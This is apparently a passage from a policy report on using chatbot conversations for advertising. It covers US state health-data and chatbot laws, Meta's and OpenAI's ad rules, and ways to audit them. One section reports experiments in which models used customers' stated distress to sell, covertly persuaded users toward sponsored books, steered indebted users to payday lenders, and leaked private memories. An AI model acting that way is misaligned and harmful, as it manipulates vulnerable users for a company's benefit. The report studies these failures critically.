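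In November 2025, customers made a related argument in a proposed class action against the cannabis retailer Uncle Ike's over trackers on its website. Mondaq's *Cannabis Retailer Sued Under My Health My Data Act* reports their claim that they hadn't received the full value of the services they paid for. Users of a free assistant would have difficulty making that claim. No court seems to have ruled in either case on what counts as injury under the Act.

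*Washington's attorney general reflects on state's privacy legislation and enforcement* (Bracy, 2026) reports that there has been little public enforcement. Attorney General Brown said in October that the law was still relatively new and that he preferred to get companies to comply without going to court where possible.

### The objections from business

The most common complaint about the Washington law is that it's unclear what counts as health data. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Confused About the Washington My Health My Data Act?* (2023) warns that the law's vague definitions could reach far beyond what people usually consider health data. They could also affect companies and people with little evident connection to Washington, partly because the Act protects anyone whose data is collected in the state. The attorney general's examples, which indicate that a shop can sell deodorant without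 a consent form, clear up some of the confusion. But the privacy lawyer Mike Hintze points out in *Washington My Health My Data Act* that this guidance isn't binding, so a court could interpret the law more broadly.

The vagueness matters less for conversations than for shopping, because few people would dispute that a question about bleeding after a scan concerns health. Messages about tiredness or a low mood are more doubtful, but a company can avoid arguing about them by leaving them out of its advert system.

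Businesses also feared many lawsuits. Quarles' *Takeaways from First Washington My Health My Data Act Complaint* reports that some experts were surprised by how few were filed, given how many companies and how much data the law covers. Bracy calls the fears unwarranted. That is fair so far, but people would have much more reason to sue if a court accepted the lost value of their data as an injury.

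The last objection is that users will lose useful services. The Act does make it harder for a baby-loss charity to advertise to women soon after a miscarriage, since hardly any of them will have agreed beforehand to let an assistant use that fact for adverts. But the assistant can still mention free support when a woman asks about bleeding, because that is part of answering her. The charity loses a way to reach her when she asks about hotels, which some women would welcome.

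### Utah's rule on what a user types

Utah's HB 452 applies to suppliers of "mental health chatbots" and took effect on 7 May 2025. Under the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), a supplier can't sell a Utah user's input or health information, or share either with a third party. The ban exempts health information that a care provider requests with the user's consent, that the user wants sent to a health plan, or that a contractor needs to keep the chatbot working. The contractor must follow HIPAA's privacy and security rules as if they applied to it.

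The law also bars a supplier from using a person's input to decide whether to show her an advert, which product or category to advertise to her, or how to present the advert. Any advert inside a conversation must carry a clear label and disclose any sponsorship or business affiliation.

Of the laws in force, Utah's comes closest to a use rule written for conversations. "User input" means any content the user provides, so nobody has to decide whether a message is health data. "I feel low" gets the same protection as "I miscarried". It also doesn't matter whether Monday's advert is contextual or based on profiling, because both kinds use her input. The rule would still apply on Thursday if the supplier used Monday's messages to choose an advert for her on another of its websites, because it would still be using her input. Unlike Washington's law, Utah's has no exception for users who consent.

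However, the supplier may use her input to decide whether to advertise the chatbot itself. It could wait until she sounded desperate and then offer its paid plan. The exception appears only in the part of the rule about whether to show an advert, so on a literal reading the supplier still couldn't rewrite the offer to mention her grief. That distinction would be hard to enforce, and selling an upgrade to a distressed user is one of the more obvious ways for such a product to make money.

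The permission to recommend a therapist may be another loophole. The advertising section doesn't prohibit a chatbot from suggesting that a user seek help from a licensed professional, "including a specific licensed professional". Lawmakers presumably didn't want to stop a chatbot from sending someone in danger to a counsellor. But the text doesn't distinguish free referrals from paid ones, so a supplier might argue that it can take a fee for each patient without labelling the recommendation as an advert.

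Utah's Division of Consumer Protection enforces the law and can impose a fine of up to $2,500 for each violation. A court can also make the supplier give up money it earned by breaking the rules. The chapter gives users no right to sue. The National Law Review describes a defence for suppliers that follow a written policy and file it with the division, but the chapter with the advertising rules doesn't contain that defence, so the defence may not apply to breaches of those rules.

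### Whether ChatGPT is a mental health chatbot

A general assistant may fall outside the Utah law. The law covers a product only if it holds conversations similar to the confidential ones a person has with a licensed therapist, and either the supplier represents that the product can provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or a reasonable person would believe that it can or will.

An app sold as an AI therapist meets both conditions, but it's less clear that the woman's assistant does. She might ask a midwife about the bleeding and a shop about the pram, rather than a therapist. The assistant's maker can also say in its terms that the product doesn't provide therapy.

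The definition doesn't depend only on what the maker says, though. If many people discuss their grief with a general assistant and it replies with coping exercises, a reasonable person might well believe that it can help with a mental health condition. But the definition applies to a technology, not to an individual chat, so a court that classed ChatGPT as a mental health chatbot would also prevent OpenAI from using a Utah user's request for a recipe to advertise cookware. A judge may hesitate to conclude that lawmakers intended this when they wrote a chapter on mental health.

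Lawmakers could solve the problem by applying the advertising rule to any conversation in which a user discusses her health or feelings, but someone would then have to classify each chat. Utah avoided that difficulty by covering all input. The other solution is to apply the rule to every chatbot, though this would also prevent saucepan adverts based on recipe requests.

### The chatbot laws of 2026

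Lawmakers in 37 states introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) reports that 11 states had passed laws on consumer-facing chatbots by June. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes the recent laws as focusing on transparency and safety protocols, and adverts don't seem to have been a priority.

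The new laws nevertheless affect the information available to advertisers. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* counts twelve laws on companion chatbots, all of which require the operator to respond when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. To do this, the operator has to detect such messages, and the resulting record could be valuable to someone selling therapy, unless another law restricts its use.

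In Washington, the My Health My Data Act would restrict that use. The state's companion chatbot law, HB 2225, takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does Oregon's SB 1546, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026) says HB 2225 covers systems that create a sustained human-like relationship with a user, but not those used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. IAPP's *A view from DC* warns that the law could cover an ordinary company chatbot designed to build brand loyalty. Individuals will be able to sue under HB 2225 in the same way as under the My Health My Data Act.

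A model bill from consumer groups, including the Consumer Federation of America, goes further on adverts than any other proposal. It is aimed at companies that sell people's chat data or use what they type to target adverts. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reported that lawmakers in Arizona and Vermont had introduced versions of it. Neither state was among the 11 that had passed chatbot laws by June. Both states' new legislatures meet in January 2027, so any bill that failed this year would have to be reintroduced.

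A June 2026 proposal in Congress would ban the sale of health and location data that people enter into AI systems (Ofonagoro, 2026, *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data*). This would protect the woman from a data broker, but wouldn't by itself stop a company that both makes the assistant and sells the adverts from using her data to target them. The proposal will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January.

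Congress could instead have weakened the state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a draft Senate bill would override state AI laws and impose a duty of care on AI companies. The November elections made an override less likely. According to *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026), Democrats won the Senate and were projected to take the House, which upset Republican plans to override state AI and privacy laws.

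### Which of the five uses the state laws cover

Washington's Act requires consent for all five uses if they draw on the pregnancy loss, and a signed authorisation if the maker sells the information (use 4). If a chatbot meets Utah's definition, HB 452 bans uses 1, 2 and 4 and most product recommendations based on a user's input (use 3). These bans apply even if the user is only sad. HB 452 doesn't clearly cover a price or a plea to stay (use 5) unless either appears in an advert.

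A Washington user can ask a company for a list of everyone who received her health data. If the company answers honestly, the list gives her another way to discover use 4. Utah's rule is easier for outsiders to test. If paired accounts in Utah consistently got different adverts after sending different messages, researchers would have evidence of a breach without showing that the system had inferred anything about health.

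## Experiments on what language models infer from ordinary text and how they sell

Most of the rules described so far matter only if an assistant infers something about a user and a company uses that inference to sell to her. Researchers have tested parts of this process and found that models can infer many personal facts from ordinary writing, and that most models use a customer's stated distress to sell when a company gives them a sales goal. But no published experiment seems to have tested whether a model can infer a pregnancy loss that the user never mentions.

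### What models infer from ordinary comments

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users. They asked the models to guess each writer's age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. In one illustrative comment, the writer complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, which is known for that manoeuvre.

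GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the facts, and one of its top three guesses was right for 95.2%. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%). A guess counted as right if it matched the judgment of the researchers, who had read the same comments and kept only the facts they felt fairly sure of. Because this left out people whose comments revealed nothing, the results don't show that GPT-4 could profile 85% of all Reddit users.

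After the researchers used a commercial tool to remove places, names, dates and numbers from the comments, GPT-4 still identified about 55% of the locations, down from 86%. A filter that deleted "pregnant" and "miscarriage" from chats would similarly leave other clues to the loss, such as mentions of the scan and the pram.

GPT-4 is now an old model. Later studies mostly assume that models can make such inferences and test what an assistant does with sensitive facts. In the *InferPriv* tests described earlier, for example, a model guessed conditions such as pregnancy from requests about food and lodging.

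### The missing test on pregnancy loss

None of the eight facts in the Reddit study concerned health. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) cites studies in which language models inferred depression, stress and suicidal thoughts from text, or picked out language associated with isolation and hopelessness. Those studies come closest to the message about feeling low.

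Research on pregnancy has mostly looked for people who mention it openly. *Discovering Cohorts of Pregnant Women From Social Media* describes software that finds posts announcing a pregnancy almost as reliably as human readers agree with one another. For *Discussions of miscarriage and preterm births on Twitter*, researchers found personal accounts by searching for "I had a miscarriage" (3,442 tweets) and "my miscarriage" (3,840 tweets). That search would miss the woman in the example because she doesn't use the word "miscarriage".

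In *Pregnant Questions* (2023), researchers asked a language model to list the unstated assumptions in questions from new and expectant mothers, so that a chatbot could give more helpful answers. For instance, a woman who asks how much alcohol she can drink while pregnant may assume that some amount is safe. An assistant could use the same skill to work out what "the scan" implies. But the researchers had already told the model that a new or expectant mother was asking, so it didn't have to infer the pregnancy.

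Current models can very likely connect the bleeding with the pram, since most human readers can. Nobody has published their error rate, especially how often they infer a loss that hasn't happened. Researchers could measure this with invented chats, including misleading ones in which the bleeding stops or a relative has bought a second pram. *Beyond PII* (2025) notes a shortage of real-world data for such studies, and real chats about pregnancy loss would be particularly hard to collect ethically.

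### Whether people notice the selling

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments, with 2,012 American readers of e-books, on how well chatbots sell. Each participant chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored". After participants had chosen, the researchers asked them whether the system had favoured any books, and which.

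| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

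The detection score is the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. When the chatbot tried to persuade people without labels, only 22.3% noticed any bias.

Moving from a search page to a chat made little difference unless the chatbot tried to persuade people. When it did, the labels reduced sponsored choices by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This result is discouraging for laws that rely on labelling, such as the ban on hidden advertising in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. A company could label the counselling app in use 3 correctly and still sell it to many of the people who saw the label.

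The selling technique most closely linked to success was adding warnings and caveats about the other books, followed by describing those books briefly and flatly. An assistant could similarly promote the counselling app by writing three warm sentences about it and one dull sentence about a charity's free helpline. Every sentence could be true, and a regulator who read only that conversation might find nothing wrong.

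Choosing a cheap e-book is very different from choosing help after a miscarriage, and the participants weren't in distress. They might have resisted more if the purchase had mattered, or less if they had been grieving.

Other work supports the finding that people miss such adverts. In *Ads That Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues put personalised adverts into a chatbot's answers. According to *LLMAdBench* (2026), their 179 participants often failed to recognise the adverts and sometimes preferred answers that didn't disclose them.

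When people do notice an advert, they seem to trust the assistant less. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) cites an experiment in which disclosing an advert made the assistant seem less neutral and lowered trust in it, even though users had asked for that kind of product. It also cites a survey in which some users said adverts would make them less willing to use personalisation. In a survey of 48 people for *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), trust and objectivity were the most common concern. An honest label may therefore lose the company some trust without doing much to protect the user, which gives companies a reason to make labels inconspicuous.

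### Sales pitches that use distress

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested whether models adapt a pitch to a customer's weakness. They wrote 540 everyday scenarios, each with two options, such as a $150 airline voucher or a $420 refund. They first recorded which option each of 15 models recommended on its own, then gave the model the goal of selling the other one.

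The customers' messages came in pairs that differed by one sentence. In that sentence, one customer wrote that she felt very anxious and couldn't think straight, and the other wrote that she felt calm and could take her time. The researchers counted the replies that used the customer's situation as a reason to accept the company's option. They then calculated how much more the sales goal increased such replies for the anxious customer than for the calm one.

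Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the company's option, and 12 used customers' stated distress or money trouble to do so. Across the nine open-weight models, distress raised the rate of exploitative replies by 6.7 percentage points, and by 14.5 points when the company wanted to sell something more expensive or faster. The models usually presented the company's option as a relief. In one scenario, the company wanted a customer with a head injury to sleep it off at home instead of going to an emergency department. Gemini-3.6-Flash recommended rest, "since you're feeling so overwhelmed right now".

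Newer models weren't consistently better or worse. GPT-4.1-mini readily exploited distress, but GPT-6.1-sol pushed the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies, whatever its instructions. The newest Gemini model in the test was among the worst, with an increase of 19.4 points for distress. Developers can evidently build a model that doesn't sell this way, but customers can't assume that the one they are using was built like that.

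The customers in this experiment stated their distress, so the results don't show what a model would do with distress it had only inferred. The researchers also measured single replies, not purchases.

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how models use inferred facts. The researchers asked 23 models to recommend flights, with instructions that gently favoured sponsored airlines whose tickets cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Details in the request, such as the customer's job, hinted at how wealthy they were. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of apparently well-off customers and 48.6% of apparently poorer ones, although nobody had told them to consider wealth.

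That difference mostly favoured poorer customers. In a second test, the researchers told ten models to promote payday lenders, which charge very high interest on short-term loans, only when this was necessary for the user's benefit. When a user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested the lenders, but each of the other nine models did so at least 60% of the time. An instruction to recommend a paid counselling app "only when it would help" might therefore do little to restrain a model.

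An assistant might help a distressed person spend money even when no sponsor is involved. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) reports on 900 sessions in which a distressed user asked Claude 4.6, GPT 5.4 or Grok 4.1 to recommend a luxury product. In some replies, the model agreed that the world was unkind, advised against the purchase and then helped with it in detail. An auditor who finds an answer recommending an expensive retreat therefore can't assume that anyone paid for the recommendation.

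Users can partly protect themselves by changing what they ask for. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight test on 12 models and added four short requests that a customer could make. The most effective request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. But customers have to suspect a sales pitch before they would think to make such a request, and few people would suspect one while asking about bleeding.

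### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Many tests of restraint draw on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that *IDP-Bench* (2026) traces to Nissenbaum's work in 2004. Under this theory, sharing information is appropriate if it fits the norms of the setting. Those norms depend on the sender, the recipient, the person the information concerns, the type of information and the conditions under which it is shared. It is appropriate for the woman to mention her bleeding when she asks for medical information, but not for that fact to end up on a hotel's marketing list, even though she typed it herself.

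A benchmark called CIMemories tests this. Each invented user has a memory of many personal facts, and the model performs tasks for that user, such as writing to a landlord. Labels specify which facts belong in each task. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) gives the example of medical history, which doesn't belong in a loan application.

Small failures add up over many tasks. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that after 48 tasks, the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct had inappropriately disclosed about 26% of the facts at least once. Special training kept the figure below 5%. These numbers should be treated with some caution because *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) found that much of the published dataset lacks labels, which makes results hard to reproduce.

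Training can also accidentally make a model worse at protecting privacy. *Privacy Collapse* describes a model that was trained to be more helpful and became worse at keeping facts in the setting where they belong. For example, it might mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A company that retrains its assistant to give better shopping advice would need to repeat its privacy tests.

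In tests that spread a secret over several sessions, Yang and colleagues also gave the model the complete history instead of selected memories. The model repeatedly stated the whole secret in 22.9% of cases, despite the instruction not to volunteer private facts, but never did so when it had no history.

These tests mainly check whether the model states the fact, so they would not catch an assistant that recommends a spa hotel because of the pregnancy loss without mentioning the loss. They would also miss indirect clues like those in the *InferPriv* messages.

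Instructions meant to restrain how models sell have had mixed results. Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest. Many then recommended fewer sponsored flights, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended more, at rates often above 90%. Jiang and colleagues told assistants not to repeat customers' emotions, finances or family details. They reported that their software could still detect exploitative replies, so the rule hadn't eliminated them, but they didn't report whether it had made them rarer.

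An instruction to ignore the pregnancy loss is therefore weak protection. A company that doesn't want a chat about the loss to influence later adverts would do better to keep that chat out of the system that chooses them.

### A filter whose flags are mostly wrong

A company that keeps adverts out of sensitive chats, as OpenAI aims to, relies on software to recognise those chats. Suppose 2,000 of 1,000,000 chats reveal a pregnancy loss, and a detector catches 90% of them (1,800) and misses 200. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,000 chats (9,980), only about 15% of its 11,780 flags are correct.

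The detector seems accurate, but losses are so rare that most of its flags come from other chats, even with a small error rate. Real detectors have the same problem. One that Jiang and colleagues built was right about 88% of the time when half the replies were exploitative. When only 9.1% of the replies were exploitative, about 65% of its flags were right. In *Towards scaling Twitter for digital epidemiology of birth defects*, Klein, Sarker and colleagues (2019) looked for mothers reporting a birth defect in their own child, but 90% of the matching tweets merely mentioned birth defects.

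These errors are tolerable if the maker only withholds adverts from the flagged chats. It then shows no adverts in about 1.2% of chats, and the people it flagged by mistake miss an advert they probably didn't want. The 200 missed chats are the more serious error, because an advert could appear beside a conversation about a loss. The maker should therefore accept more false alarms to miss fewer losses. A more sensitive detector that caught 99% of the losses and wrongly flagged 5% of the other chats would miss only 20 chats about a loss, and the maker would show no adverts in about 5% of all chats.

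If the labels were stored and each chat belonged to a different person, 9,980 people would have a false record of a pregnancy loss on their accounts. Many of them would probably be pregnant women worried about bleeding, since their chats look most like those about an actual loss. The label could affect the adverts, recommendations and prices they see for months, and they would have no reason to look for it. The detector's false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.18% for even half the labels to be right.

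A list that is wrong about most of the people on it could still be worth buying for advertisers. If a clinic advertised to everyone, 0.2% of its audience would have had a pregnancy loss, compared with 15% if it bought access to the flagged group. That is about 76 times as many for each advert shown, so the maker has little commercial reason to correct the list.

### A paired test for an auditor

An outside auditor can't inspect the detector or the labels, but could test their effects with two accounts that are identical except for the loss. Both ChatGPT accounts would need to be on the Free or Go plan, since *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that the other paid plans carry no adverts. OpenAI doesn't personalise ChatGPT's adverts in the European Economic Area, so the auditor would have to work elsewhere. The accounts should match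 in age, region, type of phone and memory settings, and a random draw should decide which one reports the loss.

On Monday the auditor uses the first account to ask how long bleeding lasts after "the scan" and how to return a pram. The auditor uses the second to ask how long bleeding lasts after a tooth extraction, and how to return a pram because a relative bought the same one. Both chats mention bleeding and a pram, but only the first suggests a pregnancy loss. If the auditor had compared the first account with one used to ask about recipes, the word "pram" alone might have caused any difference in adverts.

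For the next week, both accounts send the same messages at the same times, including Thursday's request for a quiet weekend away. The auditor records the adverts, the products in the answers and the order in which they appear. The auditor also asks from each account for the price of the same hotel room on the same dates, notes any offers of a paid plan, and later tries to cancel a plan. Neither account clicks on an advert, because a click could also cause the system to treat them differently.

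One pair of accounts would prove little, because adverts vary by chance. If spa adverts reached 10% of the comparison accounts and 20% of the accounts with a pregnancy loss, the auditor would need about 200 accounts in each group, by the standard formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The auditor should also include some pairs of identical accounts, to measure how much adverts differ by chance alone.

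A recent audit suggests that testing live assistants on this scale is feasible. For *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) ran about 3,800 sessions with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. They gave the assistants personal details of invented people, including health information, and tested what each assistant remembered. On average, the memories visible to users contained about 20% less than the assistants had stored. All five assistants also revealed some details after the researchers had deleted everything.

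An auditor should therefore not take an empty memory page as proof that the assistant retains nothing from Monday's chat, and should open new accounts for each run instead of clearing old ones. The auditor could also report the loss from another group of accounts and then delete the chat. If the adverts shown to that group still differed from the comparison group's, deletion would not have removed the chat's influence.

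Jarin and colleagues invented unusual details to tell an assistant's memory from its general knowledge. An auditor could similarly look for use 4 by giving each account its own email address. If a clinic wrote to an address that only the assistant's maker had, someone must have passed it on. This check would miss a partner that received the signal but never contacted the woman.

Fewer pram adverts for the accounts with a loss would suggest that the maker was protecting them, while more adverts for retreats or higher prices would suggest that it was using the loss to sell to them. Neither result would show that an employee intended the difference or that a label existed. But intention doesn't matter under the Court of Justice's reading of Article 9, and a consistent difference would give a regulator good reason to demand the internal records.

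Finding no difference would be harder to interpret. New accounts have little history for an advert system to learn from, and perhaps no spa was advertising that week. Assistants also have defences against automated use, so an assistant's maker might recognise the test accounts and treat them differently from real customers.

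## How Meta AI and ChatGPT keep health conversations away from adverts

Meta and OpenAI both use conversations to choose adverts, and both promise to treat health differently. Meta says it doesn't use health topics to show people adverts, while OpenAI mainly promises to keep adverts out of certain conversations. The two promises give the woman in the example different protection on Monday and on Thursday.

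### What Meta collects from a chat

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's text and voice conversations with Meta AI to choose the posts, reels and adverts they see on its platforms. Meta (2025) announced the change that October, giving the example that a chat about hiking might lead to hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or adverts for boots. Chats on WhatsApp affect what a person sees on Facebook or Instagram only if she has linked the accounts in Meta's Accounts Center.

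Users can't opt out, so the only way to keep conversations out of the system, as MacRumors (2025) pointed out, is not to use Meta AI. Meta left out the EU, the UK and South Korea at launch. It said it hoped to offer the change everywhere soon, but doesn't seem to have announced a date for those places.

According to Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, Facebook's revised privacy policy covers what users type to Meta AI, the AI's responses, the actions people request and what other people tell the AI about a user. The policy also allows Meta to share information from these interactions with "integrated partners". Naidu (2025), in *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, describes a similar change to Instagram's policy. If the woman's partner asked Meta AI how to comfort her after a miscarriage, Meta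 could therefore hold information about her loss that she never gave it.

### The complaint to the FTC and the problem of proxies

On 30 October 2025, 36 privacy, consumer, children's and civil rights groups asked the FTC to halt Meta's plan to use AI chatbot data. EPIC's *Advocates Urge FTC to Halt Meta’s Plan to Use AI Chatbot Data* (2025) summarises their letter. The groups objected that people tell chatbots about their health and relationships, and that Meta hadn't asked users to opt in. They wanted the FTC to enforce its existing orders against Meta, treat the practice as unfair and deceptive, and suspend the programme during a review. Meta's plan took effect on schedule.

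When Meta announced the plan, it said that if people talk to Meta AI about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation and several other subjects, "we don't use those topics to show them ads". Its privacy head, Christy Harris, told reporters that the company's existing policies on sensitive information "will continue to apply", according to the news report *Meta ai chats personalized advertising*.

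If Meta keeps that promise, the question about bleeding can't lead to a clinic's advert on Monday or a retreat on Thursday. But the promise applies by topic, and returning a pram counts as shopping. If Meta sorts her messages one at a time, it could discard the question about bleeding and keep the one about the pram as a sign of interest in baby products. She would then see adverts for prams, the kind bereaved mothers have complained about since 2018.

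Harris's answer doesn't deal with this problem, because Meta's existing policies had also left proxies such as "Sugar substitute" in place. Meta could solve it for chats by excluding the whole conversation whenever part of it concerns health, but Meta's announcement doesn't include such a rule.

The promise may also be limited to adverts. According to the news report, Meta won't use conversations on these subjects to personalise content, but Meta's announcement excludes them only from adverts. Under that narrower wording, Meta could still use Monday's chat to put reels about baby loss in her feed. Some women would find them comforting, but others wouldn't want a colleague to see them on their screen. If she watched the reels or joined a recommended group, Meta could treat that as ordinary activity on its platforms, which has long influenced adverts.

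### How ChatGPT chooses an advert

OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT to some American adults on 9 February 2026. The adverts are labelled and appear below replies on the Free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan. OpenAI launched them in the UK in August and announced an expansion to 31 European countries later that month (*ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe*, 2026). OpenAI says they are now available in more than 40 countries.

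An advertiser can give OpenAI "context hints", which describe the conversations where its product might be relevant. OpenAI's system compares these hints, the advert's text and the advertiser's web page with the current conversation. If the user has personalisation switched on, the system can also use past chats, memories and her responses to earlier adverts.

An auction then chooses among the eligible adverts. OpenAI calls it a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" but doesn't give the formula on its help page for advertisers. In the usual design, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up.

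Suppose a city hotel bids $4 for a click on Thursday and a spa hotel bids $3. Based on Thursday's chat alone, each has a relevance of 0.5, so the city hotel wins by 2.0 to 1.5 when bids are multiplied by relevance. If Monday's chat raises the spa's relevance to 0.8, the spa wins with a score of 2.4 and pays $2.50 for a click. This can happen without the spa targeting bereaved women or anyone labelling the user as one.

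Advertisers can also set the system to look for people likely to buy, not just click, so it could learn who tends to buy, as Meta's delivery system does.

### From a ban on health topics to approved hospitals

OpenAI's rule on health has narrowed since February. In its launch post, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company said adverts were "not eligible to appear near sensitive or regulated topics", and gave health as an example. It also said it would "expand responsibly" as its safeguards matured.

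According to the changelog at the end of OpenAI's *Ad policies*, OpenAI first published the policies in March. In April it stopped blocking adverts by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice, though it still barred them from "sensitive conversations". In July it clarified which health and financial advertisers it would accept, and in which countries. Most later updates concerned other matters, such as housing and legal services, until the 20 November version described the placement rules in more detail.

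The launch post still contains the February promise. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* noted that OpenAI had updated the post three times without changing that sentence. A user who reads it will expect more protection than the current policy gives her, which is risky for OpenAI because the FTC can act against companies that break published promises.

A reasonable argument for the April change is that a ban on every medical subject would block adverts few people would mind, such as one for toothbrushes. Someone who asks which toothbrush dentists recommend has asked for health advice but hasn't confided anything. But OpenAI's software now has to judge whether a health question is personal, which is harder than recognising that it is about health. In January, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights had already asked in *OpenAI's New Business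 Model* (2026) how a language model could make such judgements across billions of questions.

OpenAI now accepts some health advertisers in the United States, but it must approve each one first. The permitted categories include hospitals and urgent care, medical tests, supplements, health insurance, and consumer medical devices and apps. OpenAI doesn't allow adverts for health products that "prey on body image, distress, or vulnerable conditions", and it generally prohibits healthcare adverts outside the United States.

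In November the marketing company WebMD Ignite began offering American health systems advertising campaigns on ChatGPT, starting with a cardiology campaign for an academic medical centre. Pennic (2026), in *WebMD Ignite Introduces ChatGPT Advertising Offering for Health Systems*, reports that OpenAI decides which advertisers to accept and where their adverts run, and that adverts can't appear in sensitive personal health discussions.

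A hospital would most want to advertise its cardiologists to people describing their own chest pain, since they are the most likely to need one, but OpenAI says it keeps adverts out of those conversations. The campaign must therefore rely on less personal questions, such as how to choose a heart specialist. As more hospitals buy adverts, OpenAI will have more financial reason to treat borderline conversations as impersonal.

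### Why SE Ranking's figures don't show a breach

The largest published count of ChatGPT adverts comes from SE Ranking, a company that sells tools for tracking them. Search Engine Journal reports that SE Ranking collected ChatGPT's responses to 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States on 23 July 2026 and found adverts on 12,974 of them (25.94%). In the healthcare category, 28.69% of responses had adverts.

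The above-average figure for healthcare isn't evidence that OpenAI was ignoring its own rule. SE Ranking chose commercial prompts and sorted them into 20 subjects. A question about where to buy reading glasses might count as healthcare without revealing anything about the person asking. SE Ranking didn't publish the prompts with its report, so readers can't check how many, if any, resembled a personal conversation.

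The category labels can be misleading. OpenAI bans political advertising, and although adverts appeared on 28.76% of News & Politics prompts, many of those prompts were about newspaper and newsletter subscriptions.

In the data, healthcare as a commercial subject carries about as many adverts as other subjects. In 14.35% of cases, the advert was no closer in meaning to its own prompt than to a randomly chosen prompt. Thursday's unexpected spa advert may therefore just be poorly matched, and one screenshot of it would prove very little.

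### Monday's chat under the November policy

Monday's chat should carry no advert under OpenAI's policy of 20 November, which excludes adverts from "sensitive user contexts". These include a sensitive health condition affecting the user, a relative or a close friend, and emotional vulnerability, such as grief or loneliness.

This rule covers some conversations that Article 9 of the GDPR may not. For example, the father grieving for a six-year-old child would have a claim to a chat without adverts.

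The rule's effect is less certain at the start of the woman's conversation. She first asks how long bleeding usually lasts after "the scan", and the pregnancy loss becomes apparent only when she later mentions the pram. OpenAI's system considers the subject, whether it is central to the discussion and whether the user has disclosed "a sensitive personal situation". A cautious system would treat any question about someone's own bleeding as personal, but a less cautious one might classify hers as a routine medical query, for which OpenAI no longer blocks adverts by default, and show an advert for an urgent care centre.

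She could also have asked about the pram in a separate chat. That chat would look like shopping, so an advert for another pram could appear below the reply without breaking the placement rule.

OpenAI's policy states that "a passing reference alone does not necessarily make a conversation ineligible" for adverts. Suppose she writes, "I had a miscarriage last week, find me a quiet hotel by the sea." An advert may be allowed because the loss takes up only half a sentence in a conversation about hotels, but she has also disclosed a sensitive personal situation, which may rule it out. OpenAI doesn't say which consideration matters more.

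OpenAI has a practical reason for the clause: people mention illnesses in all kinds of conversations. If someone planning a family dinner mentions that her uncle is diabetic, an advert for saucepans seems harmless. The clause could be safer if it distinguished old or minor facts from recent bereavements, or if it stopped the system from using a passing mention of illness to choose adverts. The second change wouldn't hurt the saucepan seller, which doesn't need to know about the uncle.

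OpenAI uses language models and other software for most of its reviews, with some human checks, and acknowledges it will make mistakes. As calculated earlier, a filter for rare events must raise many false alarms to avoid missing real pregnancy losses. OpenAI doesn't publish how many sensitive chats its filter misses.

### Whether Monday's chat can influence Thursday's advert

OpenAI has published no rule that clearly stops Monday's chat from influencing Thursday's advert. Thursday's conversation is about hotels, so an advert can appear. If the woman has personalisation and memory switched on, OpenAI says that ChatGPT may use memories and recent chats to select the advert.

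OpenAI says on its help page for users that adverts can't appear near sensitive topics and that advertisers never receive sensitive information such as health data. Neither assurance covers this situation. The first concerns only where adverts appear. OpenAI could use Monday's chat without breaking the second, because it chooses the advert itself and doesn't need to tell the hotel anything.

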